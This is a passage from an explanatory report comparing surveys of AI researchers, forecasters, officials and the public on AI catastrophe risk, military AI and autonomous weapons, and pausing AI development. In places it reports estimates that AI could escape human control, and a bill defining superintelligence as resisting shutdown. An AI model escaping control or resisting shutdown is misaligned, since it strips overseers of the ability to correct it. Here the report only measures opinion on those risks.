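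One question in the 2018 survey asked the public for a probability. Zhang and Dafoe defined global risks as events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent saw five of 15 such risks and chose a range for the chance of each happening within ten years. For harmful consequences of AI, the midpoints of those ranges average about 44 percent, excluding people who said they didn't know.

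Zhang and Dafoe advise against taking that estimate literally, which would make the American public of 2018 far more frightened of AI than researchers have ever been. Together, the answers implied that about eight of the 15 global disasters in the survey would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that some people were drawn to the middle option, 40 to 60 percent. How people ranked the risks is probably more informative than the numbers. Respondents placed AI among the less likely and less damaging of the 15, far behind cyber attacks and extreme weather.

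The public's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe calculate that, if AI can do global harm only once it reaches that level, the answers imply about an 80 percent chance that its arrival would bring such harm. Yet only 34 percent of respondents expected its long-run impact to be bad. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a technology can do great harm and still be good on balance, but they are another reason not to compare the public's 44 percent with researchers' 5 percent.

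The public's probability estimates also depend heavily on the answer scale. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking. The Harvard audience, whose median estimate was about 50 percent, was self-selected, so its answers can't be taken to represent the public's.

Pollsters more often ask how concerned people are and report the share who are concerned. Researchers also sound more worried when asked this way. In 2023 Grace's team asked 1,345 of them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. One was a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals weren't set right. More than 30 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same was true of each of the other ten scenarios. If a poll found that 40 percent of the public was concerned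 about such a catastrophe, that result should be compared with this share of researchers. Comparing it with their 5 percent median, which is an estimate of probability, would make the public appear eight times as worried as researchers.

### Forecasters, safety leaders and officials

Experts other than researchers who publish at AI conferences have also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. The table lists several groups in order of their median answers.

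| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same study | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 15 existential-risk specialists in the same study | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (century version) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
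| US national security practitioners, 2026 | Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2050 | Below 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

The top three rows come from a Forecasting Research Institute study, which Grace and colleagues summarise. Superforecasters, people who predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments, put the risk far below the AI specialists' estimate. The specialists' estimate is imprecise because there were few of them, with a 95 percent range from about 0.5 to 10 percent. It therefore can't be reliably distinguished from the estimate of the researchers in the Expert Survey, who in any case answered a broader question.

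Forecasting elections and wars well doesn't guarantee good judgement about an event that has never happened, and nobody can score an extinction forecast in time to learn from it. The institute also asks about nearer events that people will be able to check. Experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

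The safety leaders are a small, highly selected group. In February 2026, the organisers of a conference on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine were 70 percent or higher.

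Apart from the three groups in the forecasting study, the safety leaders and the AI researchers answered the most similar questions. The leaders' median and mean were both 20 points higher than the researchers' on the century version. Most of that gap is probably due to selection, because people who think AI is likely to turn out fine rarely make a career of preventing disaster. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progress in that time may explain some of the gap.

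The wording may have raised the leaders' figures as well. The Expert Survey asked about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, while the conference organisers asked only about permanent disempowerment. Some attendees pointed out that this needn't be a disaster if human values survive. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent.

Officials gave higher estimates than AI researchers or the public, but the figures are not directly comparable because officials were estimating the chance of AI escaping human control, not of a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, of whom 87 percent were serving or former government employees. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a median estimate of 33 percent for the chance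 that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.

That question was about control of AI. Only one in four practitioners put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more, so the median must be below 10 percent. Many of them evidently think humans could lose control of AI without it causing a global catastrophe, at least before mid-century. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, draws a similar distinction. In comments reported by Axios, he expects humans to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better safeguards, but says only that most people "could die" as a result.

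The practitioners may be no more worried about catastrophe than AI researchers, 41 percent of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance on the version of the question that covered a century. The comparison is loose because the practitioners' question had a much earlier deadline, which should lower their estimates, and "global catastrophe" covers events well short of extinction, which should raise them.

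Coverage of the survey concentrated on the more alarming numbers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans ...*, led with loss of control, which 87 percent of respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's own press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), led with the finding that most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate (61 percent of those who answered both questions). This finding compares each person's estimate with their own limit, so it doesn't measure how big they think the risk is. For example, the 61 percent would include a practitioner who sees a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and would accept exactly 1 percent.

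The 111 respondents also don't represent US officials in general. The think tank found them through professional networks and respondents' recommendations, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people especially interested in AI's risks.

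### Is the public more worried than researchers?

The German study and the study of US voters asked both groups matched questions, and their results support the claim. Both studies used ratings, so neither can show how far apart the two groups' probability estimates are.

In the 2018 public survey, respondents chose one outcome, while in the 2023 Expert Survey, researchers divided 100 percent among five. The results are roughly comparable if we assume that each researcher would have chosen the outcome they rated most likely. "Extremely bad" would need at least 20 percent to rank first, and only about one researcher in ten gave it 25 percent or more, so probably about a tenth of researchers, or fewer, would have chosen it. Among the public, 12 percent chose it, or 15 percent of those who gave an opinion.

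That makes the gap on the worst outcome about five points, or somewhat more if many of the pessimistic researchers thought another outcome was even more likely. The gap is much wider on whether the outcome will be good or bad overall. Sixty-eight percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad, while only 32 percent of the public with an opinion expected a good one. As with the everyday harms in Bao's surveys, the groups differ more over whether AI will do good than over whether it will do terrible harm. The surveys were five years apart and defined advanced AI differently, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable, but these differences would have to distort the results a great deal to make the gap on the worst outcome the larger one.

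In a 2023 survey, 55 percent of the AI researchers who answered a question about people's concerns over future AI risks thought those concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But most researchers in the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Experts disagree with one another more than these surveys can show they disagree with the public. The safety leaders' median estimate is about 66 times the superforecasters', although the leaders' question also covered disempowerment. Well-known individuals are even further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of p(doom), the field's term for the probability that AI leads to disaster. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks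 such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given 10 to 20 percent, but calls any such estimate "a wild guess".

This spread limits what even a well-designed comparison could show. Suppose a pollster asked a national sample the century version and got a median of 15 percent, three times the researchers' median. The middle half of researchers' answers to that version spanned about 20 points, so at least a quarter of researchers gave roughly 20 percent or more, which would still be above the public's median.

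## Military work and autonomous weapons

Survey teams have asked researchers and the public similar questions about catastrophe, but usually not about military AI. They ask researchers whether people in their field should work on military AI, and they ask the public whether armed forces should use it. Most people in both groups object to autonomous weapons. The clearest difference is that the US public trusts the armed forces much more than researchers do.

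The best evidence on researchers comes from a survey Zhang and colleagues carried out in 2019, when few people had seen an autonomous weapon in use. By 2026, autonomous drones and ground robots had become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia, according to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Researchers might answer differently with that war in mind.

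### What researchers would refuse to build

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 conference authors, and 17 percent completed at least part of the survey. The team asked about three kinds of work: lethal autonomous weapons for the military, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and logistics algorithms for military storage and transport. Each respondent saw two of the three, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed their country's researchers doing each kind of work for the country.

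The table gives the answers in percent and the mean on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The last column gives the percentage of everyone asked who said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation took on the work.

| Work | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Neither | Support | No opinion given | Mean | Resign or threaten to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
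| Autonomous weapons | 58 | 16 | 14 | 7 | 5 | −1.3 | 31 |
| Surveillance | 20 | 21 | 26 | 28 | 5 | −0.3 | 11 |
| Logistics | 6 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |

Nearly three quarters of researchers opposed work on autonomous weapons, and opponents outnumbered supporters by about ten to one. Supporters of work on military logistics outnumbered opponents by three to one. Only 14 percent opposed logistics work, even though the question mentioned transporting weapons as well as food, which gave anyone who objected to all military work good reason to say no.

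Every group the team examined opposed autonomous weapons work on average. Researchers who took their first degree in Europe were the most opposed (mean −1.46), followed by those educated in the United States (−1.24) and China (−0.89). Only 41 respondents to this question had studied in China, but the difference between them and the European group is unlikely to be due to chance. Academics (−1.31) and industry researchers (−1.29) were almost equally opposed.

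The resignation figure is harder to interpret. "Resign or threaten to resign" was a single option, so it is unclear how many researchers meant they would actually leave. Saying in a survey that you would resign is also easier than resigning. In the survey, 45 percent of researchers said they would sign a petition against autonomous weapons work and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, about two for every three who would sign. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used computer vision (software that interprets images) to support military operations. Only "several" resigned, according to *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so a milder reaction was to be expected,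 but the contrast is still a reason not to read the 31 percent as a forecast.

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they thought of Google's decision to let its Maven contract lapse. Fifty-nine percent supported the decision and 9 percent opposed it. The question included some employees' ethical concerns but no argument for staying in the project, which may have increased support.

### Industry staff and the Pentagon

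Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed a different group, employees of US companies who listed AI skills on LinkedIn. These AI professionals may never have published a paper. The team emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a 4 percent response rate.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Aiken and colleagues conclude that the popular story of a tech industry unwilling to work with the military is doubtful.

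Their results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the two teams asked about different things. A Pentagon project could involve anything from weather forecasting to weapons, and the professionals' willingness to help depended on the purpose. In an experiment, each respondent read about one hypothetical contract and said how willing they would be to work on it. Eighty-six percent were willing to help predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, but 42 percent were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets that would make US soldiers more effective in battle.

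Those two groups had just 21 and 19 members, so the percentages stand for 18 people and 8. The margin of error on the 44-point difference is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{21} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{19}} \approx 0.27$$

or 27 points either way. The purpose of the project clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show how much. None of the contracts involved an autonomous weapon, and a headset leaves the decision to shoot with a soldier. If 11 of the 19 people were unwilling to work even on that, an autonomous weapon would probably have put off more of them.

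When respondents picked drawbacks from a list, they most often chose discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work. Far fewer chose disagreement with its mission. Just over 40 percent said they would be more willing to work on a project if it was for defence rather than attack.

A larger survey by RAND, reported in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, reached similar conclusions. It covered software engineers and other technical staff at technology companies and defence contractors. It had 1,178 respondents between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use*, and at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys and notes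 that in both, most tech professionals were comfortable working on Pentagon projects.

### Public opinion on the weapons

Ipsos, a market research company, has polled the public on autonomous weapons three times using the same question. Human Rights Watch commissioned the two later polls on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it helped to found.

Respondents were told that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones, for which humans make those decisions. They were then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In January 2017, 56 percent were opposed. Opposition rose to 61 percent in late 2018, when Ipsos polled 26 countries, and was unchanged in the winter of 2020–21, when the poll covered 28. About a fifth of respondents supported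 using the weapons in the two later polls.

These are some of the 2018 results, in percent, from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose ...* (2019).

| Country | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78 | 12 |
| South Korea | 74 | 15 |
| Germany | 72 | 14 |
| China | 60 | 32 |
| Great Britain | 54 | 21 |
| United States | 52 | 24 |
| Japan | 48 | 14 |
| Israel | 41 | 41 |
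| India | 37 | 50 |

India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents. By the later poll, 56 percent of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Ipsos warns that its online samples in India, China, Turkey and several other countries don't represent the whole population, because respondents there are wealthier, more urban or better educated.

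The share of researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons (74 percent) was 22 points higher than the share of Americans who opposed the weapons themselves (52 percent), but these figures answer different questions. A person could believe that their country's army needs autonomous weapons and still not want AI scientists to build them. The questions also differed in who would use the weapons. Zhang and colleagues specified the military of the researcher's own country, while Ipsos did not specify a user, so some Americans may have pictured a Russian or Chinese weapon and others an American one.

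The age limits and answer options differed too. The 2018 poll left out Americans over 64, and in the later poll opposition rose with age, from 54 percent among people under 35 to 69 percent among those aged 50 to 74, so a poll of all American adults would probably have found slightly more opposition. About the same share of each group took no side, 24 percent of the Americans and 19 percent of the researchers. The groups therefore differed mostly in how people with an opinion divided. Those Americans opposed the weapons by about two to one, while those researchers opposed the work by about ten to one. Wording may not account for all of this big difference, but no one can say how much would remain if both groups had answered the same question.

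More people seem to support a ban on autonomous weapons than oppose their use. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) describes a YouGov poll for the same campaign, which asked people in ten European countries in October 2019 whether their country should work towards an international ban. Eighty percent of Dutch respondents said yes, according to Swissinfo's *Most Swiss support ban on killer robots*. A year earlier, 68 percent of Dutch respondents told Ipsos they opposed using the weapons. The pollsters and samples differed, but some people who are unsure about the weapons, or even favour them, might reasonably accept a ban that binds every country.

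The most recent international survey found the public more accepting. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for Jungherr and colleagues, who asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but only in the United Kingdom did its average rating, 3.89, fall below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

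Four years of war in Europe may have changed people's minds since the earlier polls, but the question also changed. Jungherr and colleagues described "an AI-controlled defense system" on a battlefield and listed it with five less controversial uses, while the earlier question began by mentioning a UN review of moral implications. They think people would have objected more strongly on principle to an offensive weapon. Their result is evidence against the idea that the public rejects autonomous weapons in all circumstances, but it can't show that opposition has fallen.

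### Trust in armed forces

Zhang and colleagues found a wide gap in trust between AI researchers and the US public. The researchers rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The US public had rated its confidence in many of the same organisations in 2018. The team asked only researchers working in the United States or China about the US military, so the table gives separate figures for US-based researchers.

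| Organisation | All researchers | Researchers in the US | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | – | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The public gave the US military and university researchers its joint highest trust rating. AI researchers in the United States gave the military an average rating below 1, the score for "not too much trust". Only 56 of them rated it, but the 0.83-point gap between their rating and the public's has a margin of error of only about 0.2. AI researchers elsewhere trusted their own armed forces hardly more, with a mean of 0.83, so the distrust isn't specific to the US military.

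The two groups answered differently worded trust questions. The public rated its confidence in the military to *develop* AI and in the United Nations to *manage* it. The public also rated seven other organisations or types of organisation, including Google and Microsoft, on both, and the ratings for developing AI were about 0.1 points higher on average. If the difference is roughly similar for the military and the United Nations, the wording explains only a small part of either gap.

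The high share of academics in the sample may have widened the gap somewhat. Eighty percent of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68 percent of a random sample of people who didn't respond. Academics gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.54, while industry researchers gave it 1.00, though only 39 academics and 19 industry researchers answered. Even the industry average is more than half a point below the public's.

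Researchers in the United States trusted their government about as much as the public did, so general distrust of the state does not explain the differences between the two groups. Aiken and colleagues found the same pattern in their own sample of 75 AI professionals, who trusted the US military less than the public did and the US government slightly more.

The groups also disagreed about the importance of managing risks from rivalry with China. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers rated "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" at 1.77, by far their lowest rating, while the public rated it at 2.52. Part of this gap might arise because the researchers came from around the world and the public sample was American, but researchers with a first degree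 from the United States still rated it at only 1.90.

The team suspects that some researchers thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them through careful management. The wording is also ambiguous because a person who fears that China will win the race and a person who fears the race itself could both call the issue very important. The public's high rating therefore doesn't necessarily show support for competing harder.

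AI professionals' views on foreign threats seem to be related to their views on military work. In a survey by Aiken and colleagues, 40 percent of those who felt positive about Pentagon projects said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to take part, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative.

### Polls during the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026, a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic prompted several new polls. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it a deadline to allow the military broader access to its Claude models. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it refused to back down on 26 February (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military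 use*). By early March the Pentagon had formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic then sued the government.

Most of these polls asked who should set the limits rather than whether the weapons are acceptable. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults on 25 February for a technology think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 percent said that companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. Support was lower when the question spelled out the alternative, with 53 percent saying they would let companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and 29 percent saying they would require companies to give the military full access. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats and 43 percent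 of Republicans sided with the companies (ITIF, 2026).

Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, polled 1,251 likely voters. Fifty-three percent thought the government should not be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations. A larger share, 66 percent, opposed compelling access for analysing Americans' personal data.

Another poll asked about autonomous weapons directly. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. ARI published the results in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Fifty-three percent definitely wanted US policy to require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target, 20 percent probably did, and 12 percent were against it.

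Some Americans evidently want a human in charge of lethal force but don't support letting companies impose that condition on the Pentagon. If 73 percent want human approval and 53 percent would let companies restrict military use, at least 20 percent must want human approval without supporting company restrictions. The two figures come from separate samples that the same pollster took less than two weeks apart. Some of these people may be unsure, and others may think the decision belongs to an elected government.

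The public also leaned towards Anthropic in the dispute itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Among people in ITIF's poll who had heard of the dispute, 50 percent called penalising the company government overreach and 35 percent called it necessary for national security. Republicans leaned slightly the other way, 44 percent to 39. During the dispute, a question about AI weapons was partly a question about the administration, so answers from those weeks may not hold under a different one.

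The closest question put to researchers is the 2019 one about Google and Maven. Researchers backed Google's withdrawal by more than six to one, while the public in 2026 backed companies' right to set limits by less than two to one. These ratios can't measure the gap between the two groups, because it is easier to approve of one company dropping a contract than to grant every company a right to refuse. They do suggest that both groups tend to side with a company that turns the military down.

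### The weapon or the institution?

Researchers who oppose work on autonomous weapons might object to the weapon, to the military that would use it, or to both. Their answers on logistics show that the weapon matters a great deal. Both kinds of work were for their own country's military, but the mean rating was 1.8 points lower for weapons than for logistics on a scale that spans 4 points. Distrust of the military may still add to the objection, because who controls a weapon matters more than who controls a delivery schedule.

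Much of the public also objects to the weapons themselves. In the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, 66 percent of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53 percent worried the weapons would be unaccountable. These answers can't rule out distrust of armies as another reason, because it wasn't on the list of reasons Ipsos published for the same question in 2018.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to asking both groups the same question about autonomous weapons with another of the 13 issues in their survey. Researchers rated the importance of developing treaties against the misuse of these weapons at 2.47 out of 3, and the public rated it at 2.58. The difference is small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence of agreement, because people who favour the weapons can also oppose their misuse, and both groups rated most of the issues at around 2.5.

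The available evidence suggests that AI researchers and the public disagree more about trust in the military than about autonomous weapons. The gap on trust is far larger and harder to explain by question wording. This doesn't prove that distrust of the military is why researchers so strongly oppose building autonomous weapons. Testing that would require comparing the weapons answers of researchers who trust the military with those of researchers who don't. Zhang and colleagues had only 56 ratings of the US military from researchers working in the US, and they asked each weapons question of a random subset, so they had too few people for a reliable comparison.

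Jungherr and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of public support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on their seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six military uses, after controlling for people's other attitudes. More hawkish people were also more supportive, by 0.17 points for each point on the hawkishness scale. Among Americans, trust in the United States to behave responsibly in the world made little difference, at 0.06 points.

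If researchers' attitudes worked in the same way, they ought to be keener on military AI than the public is, because they expect far more benefit from AI. A pattern found among the public in 2026 may not hold for researchers in 2019, and trust in a country's conduct isn't the same as trust in its military. But the mismatch suggests that researchers' opposition has a source other than their general view of AI. One possibility is that they were answering a more personal question because, unlike most members of the public, they might be asked to help build an autonomous weapon they approved of. Surveys could test how much of the apparent gap this explains by asking researchers whether their military should use such weapons, and the public whether AI scientists should build them.

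## Slowing or pausing AI

Surveys on the speed of AI development have the same weakness as those on military AI: hardly anyone has asked researchers and the public the same question. Public opinion is also easy to misreport here, because headlines often merge five different questions:

- Is AI developing too fast?
- Should it slow down, and continue at a lower pace?
- Should it pause for a limited time?
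- Should it stop until somebody shows that it is safe?
- Should governments ban it, with no set end?

A person can say yes to some of these questions and no to others without contradiction. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a pause because they expect China to carry on. Someone else might accept a six-month pause but not permanently slower development. A pause until AI is shown to be safe would amount to a ban if nobody could ever show that.

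### Is AI moving too fast?

In three polls from 2026, nearly two thirds of US adults thought the pace of AI was too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports Pew Research Center's poll from 17–23 February. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in its poll with *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, asked about AI development in the United States on 24–28 September. The table gives the answers in percent. The September figure for "about right" comes from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

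| Poll of US adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| May–June 2026 | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| September 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The three polls differ more than the "too fast" column suggests. In February, 16 percent of people said they weren't sure, while in September nearly everyone chose one of the three main answers. Among those who chose a main answer, 75 percent said "too fast" in February, 74 percent in early summer and 65 percent in September. Concern about the pace of AI may have eased, or people with no firm view may have chosen "about right" when they had no easy way to say they were unsure. The polls can't show which explanation is right because three different organisations ran them.

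The polls also differ on who is worried. In early summer, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In September the figures were 76 and 54 percent, as Labow reports, which widened the gap between the parties from 5 points to 22. According to Fortune's story, President Trump had by then spoken against slowing AI down, which may have influenced Republicans. The results by age also conflict. Adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to tell YouGov that the pace was about right, but in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

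Other polls about the speed of AI don't measure whether people want its development slowed. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, six in ten registered voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly in the United States. A voter could say that because their employer has introduced a chatbot, without having any opinion on how fast companies should build new models. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans found AI's development faster than they had expected, but someone enthusiastic about AI might well say the same.

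People may think AI is moving too fast without caring much about the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

### From slowing down to a ban

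CBS News concluded from its September 2026 poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Few other pollsters have distinguished between slowing and stopping.

Just Capital, a think tank and ratings organisation, designed and ran an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 72 percent supported "pausing or slowing" development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and half of those supporters felt strongly. The report calls this support for a pause, but people who only wanted development to slow would also have said yes. Support for a pause alone, described in the same way, should therefore be no higher than 72 percent and could be much lower.

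The 72 percent is also 8 points higher than the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. If both figures are right, some people would slow AI down even though they're content with its speed. One possible reason is that the question paired a slowdown with more careful evaluation of each model. Just Capital used volunteers instead of a probability sample, so the difference may also reflect who took part.

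Some supporters of a pause are mainly concerned about problems other than catastrophe. When Just Capital asked supporters what they most wanted companies to address during a pause, 21 percent named data privacy and security, 20 percent named safety, loss of control or harm by AI, and 16 percent named accuracy. Forty percent of all respondents said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance during a pause, so at least 12 percent of respondents must have supported slowing or pausing AI while also considering that loss a major problem.

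Support was highest among daily AI users. Seventy-eight percent of them backed slowing or pausing AI, and 49 percent did so strongly. They were also more likely than others to call each of the five possible downsides in the survey a major problem.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters. Given two choices, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The headline replaces "careful" with "slow". Some voters probably did mean slow, but a company can also be careful by spending more on testing without slowing down.

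In a survey of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, just under two thirds backed pausing AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three quarters wanted slow, regulated development. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute, which has itself called for a pause, published them.

A year later, in late September 2026, the firm asked 1,000 registered voters about a more specific technology, superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters who oppose companies building superintelligence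 don't necessarily want a law against it, and some might accept it from a government laboratory.

Another September poll, by the polling firm Data for Progress, did ask about a law. It described a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68 percent supported it, Common Dreams reports. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Voters had to accept or reject both measures together, so the result doesn't show how many would support a pause alone or a ban alone. The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes resisting human attempts to shut it down, and few people are likely to want a machine that does that.

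### The pace researchers prefer

In the 2023 Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
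| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Researchers were almost evenly divided between slower progress (35 percent) and faster progress (38 percent). The survey had no option for a halt, and the closest answer was "much slower". Three times as many researchers chose "much faster" as chose "much slower". Some who chose "somewhat slower" might still have accepted a short pause to lower the average speed.

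Researchers concerned about safety didn't always want AI development to slow down. In the same survey, 70 percent thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. If similar groups of researchers answered this question and the one about pace, at least half of those who wanted more safety research were happy with the current pace or wanted a faster one.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when "we should build AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and developing more powerful and general systems as fast as possible.

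Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and 36 percent of them preferred rapid development. Field found little consensus on timing within or between the professional groups. Views on control seemed to affect these preferences. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (a mean of 3.4 on a 1 to 5 scale), while those who would never build it mostly disagreed (1.8).

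These groups are too small to represent their professions. The published percentages for each type of job match a sample of 86 people, made up of 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven people in other jobs. If that breakdown is right, the 36 percent in industry were five people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the overall result also depends partly on how many of its members Field invited.

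Experts can be much more united when a question includes a condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI developers could halt work together, cites an earlier survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories trying to build AGI should pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". This statement is hard to disagree with, because "sufficiently dangerous" arguably already means dangerous enough to justify a pause.

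That 93 percent isn't comparable to the two thirds of Americans who would pause until safety is proven, because the two groups endorsed different rules. The experts' rule lets development continue until somebody finds a danger, so a company could proceed if the evidence were unclear. The public's version would stop development in that case.

### A matched question about one kind of AI

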